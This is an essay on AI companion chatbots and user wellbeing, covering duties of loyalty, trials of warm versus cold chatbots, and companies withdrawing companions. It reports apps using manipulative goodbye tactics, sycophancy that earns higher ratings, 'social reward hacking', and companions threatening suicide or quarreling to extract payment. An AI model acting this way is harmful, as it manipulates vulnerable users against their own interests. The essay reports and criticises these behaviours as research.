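Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen argued against the proposal in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019). They compared a company that depends on targeted advertising to a doctor who earns most of his income by helping other businesses market things to his patients. They thought nobody would expect such a doctor to be loyal to his patients. Facebook's directors also owed duties to shareholders under the law of Delaware, where it was then incorporated, and those shareholders profited from the practices that users needed protection from. Khan and Pozen feared that the flattering title of fiduciary would leave the business model unchanged and draw attention away from stronger remedies, such as breaking up dominant firms.

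Balkin replied in "The Fiduciary Model of Privacy" (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law required loyalty to users, shareholders could not demand disloyalty, just as they cannot demand tax evasion. He agreed that competition law was also necessary, and saw no reason to choose between it and a duty of loyalty. His argument seems to answer the point about Delaware. It answers the point about the imagined doctor less well, because a company that earns more by being slightly disloyal will keep testing how much disloyalty a court can detect.

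Even so, a duty of loyalty would limit how a company uses what it learns about its users, which a promise of privacy does not. Facebook said its analysis of Australian teenagers was anonymous. But a doctor who told a cosmetics firm which weekdays her young patients felt worst would betray them even if she kept every name secret. OpenAI's promise that advertisers will never see a chat covers only confidentiality. A duty of loyalty would also govern whether OpenAI may use the widow's evening chats to decide what to sell her. Since Balkin allows advertising, a court would have to determine how much of that use she could reasonably have expected when she started typing.

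## A trial of chatbots built to seek a relationship

A chatbot company that owed its users loyalty would have to know what was good for them. It already knows a lot about what they like, because people rate replies and either come back or stay away. Researchers have begun to test whether those signals also show what people need, in which case the company could be loyal by giving users whatever they enjoyed. In one trial, more than 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for a month, and some of the chatbots were built to seek a relationship with them.

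### Users who change as they talk

Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what people intend or value. Long use of a system can change what its user wants, so Kirk and colleagues call for "socioaffective alignment", which takes that influence into account. A system trained to win a user's approval can do so by serving her better or by making her easier to please.

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clear up. Kirk and colleagues call it social reward hacking when a system uses friendliness, flattery or apparent intimacy to shape what a user wants or perceives. This earns the system longer conversations or better ratings in the short term but harms the user's well-being later. They consider this most worrying when nobody intends it, because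 such effects are hard to notice.

Ordinary encouragement can look much the same. *Does AI give you a warm inner glow*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives the example of a chatbot that urges a discouraged language learner to keep going. The chatbot changes what she feels like doing and keeps her in the conversation, but learning the language was already her goal.

The essay describes three dilemmas that such relationships create within a person, and ties each to a need from self-determination theory. The first is between the person's present and future selves. Suppose the widow's husband always did the household accounts. A chatbot could deal with each bill as it arrives, which she would like, or take her through a few until she can manage them herself, which would do more for her competence. The second is about the boundary between the person and the system. After months of nightly conversation,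 it may be impossible to tell which of her preferences are her own, which threatens her autonomy. The third is between an AI companion and other people. A companion might partly meet her need for relatedness, but someone used to a partner who never disagrees may find real friendships harder. Kirk and colleagues add that loneliness often comes before strong attachment to an AI system, so each could increase the other.

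These dilemmas are serious only if what people want from a chatbot differs from what is good for them, and an essay can't establish that it does.

### Five settings from cold to warm

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the essay, also led a trial to find out. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one language model that differed in warmth, and randomly assigned each participant one version.

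The researchers controlled the chatbots' warmth with a steering vector. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation to produce a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers that software adds at a chosen layer to push the replies in a particular direction. To make theirs, the researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, but one sought a relationship and the other avoided it. Software then adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

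If h stands for the model's own numbers at that layer and v for the vector, the steered model carries on with

h + λv

where λ is the dose. The researchers set λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual. At −1 it was formal and impersonal. At 1 it joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, confided in the user and showed concern for her.

Participants might have talked the model out of a written instruction to be warm, though an instruction would have been simpler. Instructions also gave the researchers less control. Each step up in the instructions changed GPT-4o's rated warmth about a third as much as a matching step in the vector changed that of the researchers' model, Llama-3.1-70B. In a separate test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose evenly with the vector's strength, and the replies stayed coherent.

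The main trial had 2,028 participants, chosen to match the UK adult population. They talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional and personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. In a second study, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and were questioned again a month later.

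A third of participants had already used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT.

### Four weeks of conversation

After each conversation, participants rated their model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as participants came to find the warm models less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. Participants never found the warm models more helpful than the cold ones.

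A company that trains a model on first reactions will therefore overestimate how much people will keep liking its warmth. Participants still preferred the warm models at the end of the month, though. They liked the moderately warm setting, 0.5, better than the warmest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28, which is closer to the most appealing setting than to the coldest.

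Each week, participants also rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure the researchers call separation distress. It averaged six points higher with the warm models and rose by nearly two points a week across all the models, a little faster with the warmer ones. Participants felt less understood by their model as the weeks passed, and this decline was also faster with the warmer models.

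Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Many people feel a little sad when a course or a holiday ends, so the rise may reflect fondness for the chatbot rather than dependence on it.

The researchers did not want to rely only on questionnaires, so at the end they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Pay was fixed, so anyone who accepted was not paid for the extra time. About 44 per cent accepted, compared with 28 per cent in the single-conversation study. Some people using the coldest model also accepted, perhaps out of curiosity about how it would respond, and about one in six of them felt worse about it afterwards.

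People who had talked to a warm model also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about six points higher than people who had talked to a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The warm models made people more inclined to call their chatbot a friend, although on average people still thought of it as a tool.

A valuable friendship might have improved the participants' health. The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Warmth had no discernible benefit for either. The difference between warm and cold models was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.05 for social health, and both estimates were compatible with no effect. (A standard deviation measures how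 widely people's scores vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) Warm conversations left people in a slightly better mood than cold ones, by about three points out of 100, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

The subject of the conversations mattered more than the warmth. People who talked about emotional and personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations, than people who talked about politics. Compared with participants in the single-conversation study, the politics group had improved while the emotional group had stayed about the same, so the difference does not look like evidence of harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct damage but took up time people could have spent on something better for them.

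That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on warmth. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so those who had a month of conversations may have differed from those who had only one conversation. Neither study included a group that never used a chatbot, so the trial can show how the effects of a warm model differ from those of a cold one, but not how participants would have fared without either.

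### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using the distinction between liking and wanting from research on addiction. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the pull towards having it again. The two usually go together, but the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued that in addiction a person craves a drug more while enjoying it no more than before, or even less.

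The researchers looked for this pattern in individual participants by estimating whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting by separation distress. In 23.0 per cent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming.

The figure sounds worse than it is, because the method counts any rise in wanting and any fall in liking, however slight. The preprint's first version put this group at 23.4 per cent, with wanting rising in about 68 per cent of participants and liking falling in about 42 per cent. If the two trends had been unrelated, about 29 per cent would have shown both. The actual share is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together. Feeling sad that something has ended is also not quite the same as craving it.

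The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express it as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology that tells how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to come to harm:

NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The number is 23 for warm models compared with cold ones. If 23 people talked to a warm model, one more of them would be expected to show the pattern than if they had all talked to a cold model, or about four extra people in every hundred. The number is 11, or about nine extra people in every hundred, for discussing emotional matters with a warm model compared with discussing politics with a cold one. The first version of the preprint gave 20 and 12 instead of 23 and 11, so the numbers depend somewhat on the details of the analysis.

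This calculation counts a pair of questionnaire trends as "harm", but nobody has shown that the people who had them were injured. Novelty probably explains part of the difference. The warm models started with high ratings and had further to fall, while distress rose in every group. A participant whose liking for a warm model fell could still like it more than she would have liked a cold one.

Still, the trial undermines the idea that a user's wants reveal her needs. Warmth made people more attached and more interested in future AI companionship, without any measurable gain in their emotional or social health. In Wiggins's terms, wanting something more is no evidence that going without it would harm her. A strong enough craving can create a need of its own, as with Frankfurt's addict, but nothing in the trial suggests that many participants developed such a craving in twenty short conversations.

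How far this applies to the widow is uncertain. The participants were a cross-section of the public, so most were not newly bereaved or in crisis. They talked briefly, for pay, at times the study set, whereas she writes every night for as long as she likes. The model was an open one from 2024, much less capable than today's assistants. A better model might be more useful to her, or harder for her to leave. The first version of the preprint reports that lonelier people were more susceptible to the chatbots' influence, so a population average may understate the effect on someone like her.

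### Advice and flattery

People also go back to chatbots for advice, and many act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 people in Britain a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The model also made suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5 per cent of the control group said they had followed them. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed its advice.

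Following the advice did not make the personal conversations more valuable than the ones about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Those who followed advice reported greater well-being than those who ignored it, but the same was true for advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

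Participants reported their own behaviour, and may have misremembered it or said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. A study with money at stake gives some reason to doubt such reports. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants with a chance of winning £97 decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI system's advice to a human adviser's, but neither changed how much they gave. This is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that an AI system raised donations, because that system was meant to raise them and this one had only been told to discuss the decision. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly, which is another sign that people don't follow AI advice blindly.

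Flattery is a clearer case of users approving of something that may be bad for them. In March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues published a study of sycophancy in *Science*. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), they found that chatbots tended to side with people who asked for personal advice, even those who described harmful or illegal behaviour.

In the preprint of October 2025, the researchers reported that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

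Suppose the widow quarrels with her daughter about whether to sell the house, and the chatbot tells her the daughter is being selfish. She may give the reply five stars and miss the next Sunday call. If the company trains its next model on such ratings, that model will probably take her side even more readily, which is a fairly pure case of social reward hacking.

Willingness to reconcile is an imperfect measure of what is good for people, though. Someone whose partner bullies her may be right to feel surer of herself and to stop apologising. But a sycophantic model would encourage the bully just as much, because it agrees with users whether or not they are right.

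### Studies that found less loneliness

In other experiments, published as "AI Companions Reduce Loneliness" (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another of their studies, participants who talked to a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each conversation. The benefit seemed to come largely from feeling heard.

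Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. They were lonelier than typical students but felt well supported, and 3 per cent said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include people who had found the app unhelpful and stopped using it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a less encouraging result from another four-week trial, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day, and varied whether participants typed or spoke to it and whether they discussed personal subjects. In the later version of the paper, none of these variations had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose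 to spend more time with the chatbot fared worse on these measures, whichever group they were in.

That last result doesn't establish cause, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation at random but let people decide how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, loneliness may have led them to use it more, or both. If a lonely person starts chatting more, the chatbot's company shouldn't take that as proof that the chatbot is hurting her, and certainly not as proof that it is helping.

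### How the results fit together

A chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening but leave it unchanged after a month. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt around the time they talked to a chatbot, over a week at most, while Kirk and colleagues measured participants' general health after four weeks. Similarly, painkillers work for hours, but a trial that measured people's health a month later might find no difference.

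The studies also compared chatbots with different alternatives. Talking to a companion app may well be better than watching videos or sitting alone, even if a warm chatbot is no better than a cold one and talking about one's marriage is no better than talking about a hobby. If ordinary conversation provides most of the benefit, adding intimacy may make people more attached without doing them much more good. Kirk and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but a trial with both a cold-chatbot group and a group without a chatbot would test it properly.

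The results also depend on who took part. People who use companion apps tend to be lonelier than average, so they have more room to feel better. In a cross-section of the public, many participants already have friends and a partner, so there may be little loneliness for the chatbot to relieve.

Some people may have benefited even if the average effect was small. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the plausible range for the average effect of warmth on social health ran from −0.04 to 0.13 standard deviations. If everyone else stayed the same, the upper end would allow one person in ten to have gained more than a full standard deviation, and the lower end would allow one in twenty-five to have lost a full standard deviation. Large gains and losses could also have cancelled out. Luettgau and colleagues looked at individual changes and found that about 6 to 8 per cent of people got worse on short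 tests for depression and anxiety, at similar rates whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. These results can't identify which of those people would have got worse without the conversation.

### What an average leaves out

For the widow, the important comparison is between her winter with the chatbot and her winter without it, but no trial can observe both. A month with no change in her loneliness is a loss if she would otherwise have gone back to the choir in January, but it means the chatbot has done her some good if she would otherwise have grown lonelier each week.

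What the chatbot replaces therefore matters at least as much as how warm it is. Kirk and colleagues think the harm may come mainly from conversations with AI crowding out healthier things. A conversation at midnight may replace little except the radio, but one at six in the evening might replace a call from a friend. A chatbot with data only on how long she talked and how highly she rated it could not distinguish these cases.

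The user is a better judge than the company of whether she needs the chatbot or only wants it, though not a perfect one. She knows whether she has started ignoring phone calls, and whether she feels better the next morning or only while she types. To learn more, she might try a week without it if someone could check on her. Missing the chatbot in the first few days would show that she wanted it, but might not show whether she needed it.

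## Companion apps when the user or the company leaves

Some companion apps make it hard to leave even for the night. When a user says goodbye, these apps reply that she is leaving too soon or that they cannot do without her. The company can also end the relationship by changing the software or shutting it down. In both cases the company has let an attachment form, and has often encouraged it, so it may owe the user more than it did when she signed up.

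### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three collections of conversations for sixty farewell phrases, from "goodbye" to "ttyl". These appeared in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations with two newer companions. Among the longest conversations, the rate passed 50 per cent. A company that wants users to stay can use these farewells to detect when they intend to leave.

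To see what companies do with that signal, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. It exchanged four messages with each companion and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper calls these goodbyes "real farewells", though no real user sent them. Two researchers then judged which of the 200 replies collected from each app were manipulative.

On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation. None of its replies were manipulative, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. Including Flourish would lower the overall rate to about 31 per cent.

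De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the six tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye when instructed, and received one of six replies at random. They could then stop or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Jessie's reply in the experiment | Average messages sent after the goodbye |
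|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | 34% | They were only just getting to know each other | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | Jessie exists only for the user and needs her | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | The user is going without giving an answer | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | Jessie has one more thing to say | 3.60 |
| Restraint | 13% | Jessie grabs the user's arm and won't let go | 1.59 |
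| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| None (comparison group) | Not applicable | Jessie wishes the user a calm day | 0.23 |

(The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic.)

Every tactic kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The paper's headline finding is that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times, but the increase is that large because hardly anyone wrote anything after the polite goodbye. The most effective tactic kept people for 98 seconds instead of 16. Losing 82 seconds is minor for one person, but an app would gain a great deal of use if this happened every night with millions of people.

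Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", but enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. Anger explained part of the rise in messages and words under all five tactics but none of the extra time, so angry participants probably sent a quick retort and left. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43 per cent, the person was polite, including one participant who reassured Jessie that she had been "more than enough".

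People may abandon products that annoy them, but the tactic that held them longest, "one more thing", was among those they minded least. In an experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 74 out of 100 when the app grabbed the user's arm and 70 for "I need you", against 46 for a neutral goodbye. "One more thing" averaged 43, about the same as the neutral goodbye, so a company that watched only its complaints would have no reason to drop it.

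The participants were paid strangers who had talked with Jessie for fifteen minutes. A version with only five minutes of conversation gave the same result, but neither is long enough to form a relationship. Among these strangers, the plea that Jessie needs the user was the least effective, and guilt explained none of its effect. It could work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night since her husband's funeral, but nobody has tested this.

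### What attached users describe

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen people who had dated an AI companion. They came from seven countries, nearly all were aged 18 to 25, and most also shared parts of their chats. Some had used companion apps, and others had fallen for ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

Many of the companions claimed to need the user. When one young man said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman said her companion asked every morning whether she really loved him and would not accept her answer. Another woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, who said he would kill himself if she left. She was frightened even though she knew he was not a real person.

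One student's companion would quarrel with her and then block her. She used up her free messages for the day winning him back, and after that she had to pay. Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's urge to build and look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interest and against their own.

Chen and Hiniker write that the companions are "designed" to hold on to people. That goes a little beyond their evidence, since they saw users' accounts and chats but not any company's plans. A language model trained on many love stories could write like a jealous boyfriend without being instructed to. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether the goodbye tactics come from a developer's instructions or from training. The cause matters for blame but much less for what the company should do now, because its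 staff can test for these replies as easily as the researchers did.

Chen and Hiniker's *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a second paper based on the same interviews, describes how the relationships went. Seven of the sixteen participants had broken up with their companion, and five of the seven had gone back. One of them could not manage more than a few days apart and compared it to taking drugs. Others left with little trouble, including two who had needed help with a bad few weeks and got it. One man lost interest when his exams were over, and one woman deleted the app about two months after starting it, once she had recovered from a break-up with a human boyfriend.

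Chen and Hiniker ask whether what users want is what they need. Their participants mostly thought so. One woman took her medication more reliably because her companion encouraged her. An autistic man would go to his room during a meltdown, talk to his companions for twenty minutes and come back calm. But another man stopped taking his medication and quit therapy, and he also considered this a success. The researchers point out that patient and therapist should usually decide together when to end therapy. He may have been right, but his only adviser was a companion that depended commercially on his coming back.

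A participant who took her worries to her companion said she didn't know whether it gave her the right answer or "just the answer I wanted to hear". We can't learn much more about this question from sixteen people's memories, but they show that a companion can both meet a real need and make it harder for the user to notice the needs it doesn't meet.

### Whether the user chose a clingy partner

Companies could argue that people enjoy difficult characters in fiction, and that an adult who picks a jealous boyfriend on a companion app has chosen jealousy. On this view, the app is working as intended if he sulks when she leaves, and objecting to it is hard paternalism about other people's love lives.

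The defence is right about some users. Several interviewees used companions to explore fantasies they would not have wanted in real life, and they knew what they were doing. A rule that every companion must be calm and well adjusted would take this away from them and make for dull fiction.

This defence doesn't fit the audit, though. The accounts or conversations were new, the talk was casual and only four exchanges long, and nobody asked for a companion who couldn't bear to be left. On some apps the replies came from randomly selected popular characters, so a few may have been possessive by design. But Replika offers a single companion, which it advertises as caring, and 31 per cent of its replies were manipulative. The defence also doesn't fit the woman with the suicidal character. Another user had based him on a man in a novel she had not read, and at first he seemed a gentleman. By the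 soft paternalist's standard, her choice was uninformed, and a one-sentence warning on the character's profile would have helped.

People also change their minds. One participant told her companion that she disliked how he turned every subject to sex, and he answered that it was part of his nature. A human partner could not excuse this by pointing out that she had once agreed to go out with him, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to.

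A more serious problem is that the defence appeals to the user's choice while overriding her choice to leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes serving what a person wants now from serving what she wants on reflection, using the example of handing a cigarette to somebody who is trying to quit. The clingy goodbye is worse than the cigarette because it serves neither want. At ten at night the widow wants to go to bed, and on reflection she would also say that she should.

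A company could keep the fiction while letting users leave without resistance. A jealous character may complain when the user's character leaves a ball in the story, but the companion can just say goodnight when the user says she is logging off. Software will sometimes confuse the two, and a button that ends the session without a reply from the character would deal with most of these mistakes. Chen and Hiniker similarly recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully.

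### Replika in 2023

Replika is a case where the company left its users. The app lets people design a companion and talk to it for years. At the time, about half its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Subscribers could make the companion a partner or spouse, flirt with it, and role-play sex. A lifetime subscription cost $299.99.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that Replika must immediately stop processing Italians' data. It cited reports that minors could reach sexual content through the app and warned of the risk to emotionally fragile people. Luka, the company that makes Replika, had twenty days to respond or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, so companions that had returned their users' advances the week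 before now answered them with "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to the Italian order. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that March that the removal had nothing to do with Italy. Either way, the order concerned Italians' data and did not require Luka to change the companions of adults outside Italy. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million, mainly because the company had no proper legal basis for using people's data and no working age check.

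Luka had not told users the change was coming, and they did not know whether it would last. On Reddit they wrote about heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. On 24 March, the company let everyone who had joined before 1 February restore their old companion.

De Freitas and colleagues studied 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the Replika update, and about 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022, and a different Replika update that June produced no such rise. The reaction lasted nearly a month.

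This is good evidence that the change upset people, but weaker evidence about how badly it hurt them. A program sorted the posts by emotion, and sad posts did not clearly outnumber angry, fearful or surprised ones. Unhappy customers also post more than contented ones, so the count cannot show how many of Replika's users were grieving, or whether any one person's health got worse.

Two surveys suggest that the grief was real for some. In one, 101 users recruited on Reddit said they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. In the other, 120 users imagined losing various things forever. They expected to mourn their Replika at 64 on a scale of 100, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be just as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing their Replika, so mourning and disappointment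 seem to be separate feelings. Both samples came from fan communities, where the most devoted users gather.

Other platforms have had similar cases. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, and compares the language of related Reddit communities before and after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately. Responses tended to be worse when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship, and when the company gave users little help with the transition. The researchers mostly included a change only if users had visibly protested, so the study can be used to compare how badly users reacted to different changes, but not to estimate how often users accept a change without distress.

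### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since 2024, and many people liked its warm, flattering manner, though OpenAI never sold it as a companion. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. It wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with one system that would choose a model for the user.

People protested the withdrawal of GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to Do and colleagues, Huiqian Lai's study of the movement found that some protesters depended on the model for their work, while others were attached to it as an irreplaceable companion. They also minded having been given no choice. Within about a day, Sam Altman said that paying subscribers could have the model back. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if the company ever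 retired GPT-4o.

OpenAI gave that notice on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, and that newer models let people adjust warmth and personality. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 per cent could be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, and this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then it faced lawsuits over what ChatGPT had said to people in crisis, but it did not give their safety as a reason for the retirement.

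The second withdrawal was better than the first because users had fifteen days to prepare, though it is doubtful that fifteen days is "plenty" for somebody who has confided in a model for a year and a half. The return in August also let the company charge for users' attachment, whether or not it meant to. Subscribers could keep GPT-4o for six months at $20 or more a month, while users on the free tier lost it on the first day and never got it back.

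The companies' aims also differed in the two cases. Restricting sexual content to protect fragile users is paternalism, at least towards the adults among them. Retiring an old model because few people use it is an ordinary business decision, so the objections to paternalism don't apply. But losing the voice she talked to every night can hurt a user just as much.

### Removing an attachment that may be harmful

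One view is that a company should end an attachment it believes is bad for its users, because it would be wrong to keep supplying something harmful just because people crave it. On this view, the grief on Reddit proves very little. If a product were addictive, its users would be miserable for the first few weeks without it. Both Do and colleagues and the Replika study measured those weeks, so we don't know from them how the same people felt a year later. Some may have been relieved, and a person who is deeply dependent on something is not the best judge of whether to give it up.

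This argument has some support from users. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees put her phone in a drawer to keep herself from texting her companion when she should have been studying, and said she would have liked some help.

The opposing view is that a company which ends the attachment without asking harms the people it claims to protect. It often harms the most attached users most, because they tend to have the fewest other people to turn to. It also removes a way of meeting a need while the need remains. Some interviewees said they went back to a companion they had left because they were lonely. In Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds's terms, the protection has added a pathogenic vulnerability.

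Milder safety measures can have the same effect. In Chen and Hiniker's second paper, a woman describes confessing her love to a chatbot, which gently told her to love somebody in the real world. The restriction hurt her and failed to protect her, because she kept at it for three or four days until the chatbot agreed to be her partner. Another participant quarreled with her companion whenever its maker tightened the rules, because the companion became colder and she took that as a broken promise.

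The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a case for ending some attachments and most of the second is about how to end them. Protecting Replika's users did not require Luka to act overnight and without explanation against people who had paid for a virtual spouse. Speed is justified when the danger is immediate, such as when a companion encourages suicide or has sexual conversations with a child. When a competent adult's attachment is at worst harming her slowly, the company has time to tell her what it has found and ask what she wants.

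The company can reasonably stop selling the feature to new customers. But if she understands the evidence and still wants to keep the companion, the company has a much weaker case for taking it from her, partly because she has built her evenings around it and partly because the company invited her to. Goodin's argument from dependence also supports letting her keep it.

### Users who are content

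Many attached users are not in any trouble. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure storytelling. It looked for signs of overreliance, such as leaving important judgements to the companion or having difficulty stopping. At least one sign appeared in 63.2 per cent of conversations, and observable harm to the user or her relationships appeared in 10.5 per cent.

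Most people who showed a sign of relying on a companion showed no sign of harm from it. The researchers will have missed some harm, because a transcript shows only what the user types, and a woman who has stopped seeing her friends may never mention it. But far more users showed signs of reliance than of harm, and Nguyen and colleagues hold that affection for an AI system can be meaningful without undermining anyone's well-being. They recommend that companies respond to patterns that recur and build up rather than to single remarks.

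Concern can also harm contented users. Several of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed hid their relationships for fear of ridicule, and one called this the worst part of having a companion. Another said hers gave her the confidence to make friends when she started college. If the widow sings on Tuesdays, rings her daughter on Sundays and says goodnight to a chatbot in between, there is nothing to fix. A company that sent her warnings about dependence would be treating her affection as a symptom. It should mostly leave things as they are, and be honest with her about how long it can do so.

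### What would make a parting fairer

In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have a duty of care to users who invest emotionally or financially in a companion. They ask companies to be clear about how long a system will last and to let people take their data with them. Three of the four authors work at Google and the fourth is a visiting researcher there, so people inside the industry think it could meet this standard. Besides notice and data export, a company might offer tapering and continued access, and each of these measures deals with a different part of the loss.

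Advance notice makes the loss less of a shock and gives people time to say goodbye, tell a friend or find other help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, and the warning helped the more attached participants most. Notice does not help someone who will have nobody to talk to afterwards, and for some people a fixed date may bring two weeks of dread. That still seems better than finding the companion changed without warning.

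Tapering, in which the companion gradually becomes less available or less intimate, would suit a user who finds the habit hard to break, wants to cut down and has agreed to a plan. A user who hadn't agreed would only notice someone she loves growing cold, which could hurt more than a clean ending. None of the studies here tested tapering. Knox and colleagues suggest a gentler idea, taken from the Tamagotchi, a digital pet that children kept in the 1990s. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which distressed their owners, but some that were well looked after grew up, found a partner and moved away. Knox and colleagues observe that relationships with companions otherwise have no natural end, and that some users feel guilty about abandoning them. A story in which the companion is fine might relieve that guilt, though it would do so by encouraging the belief that the companion could have suffered.

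Data export lets users keep a shared history they would otherwise lose. The widow has typed in weeks of her husband's stories, and they are hers whatever happens to the app. With her chats in a file, she could also try to rebuild the companion elsewhere. Jaime Banks studied 58 users of the companion app Soulmate and found that many tried this when it closed. A copy may not satisfy them. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), people are likely to feel that they have lost the original when an update changes several of the traits by which they recognised it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wondered after every update whether her companion was still himself, or another model that had inherited his memories. Export also doesn't help users whose attachment was harmful to begin with, and may let them continue it with a less scrupulous company.

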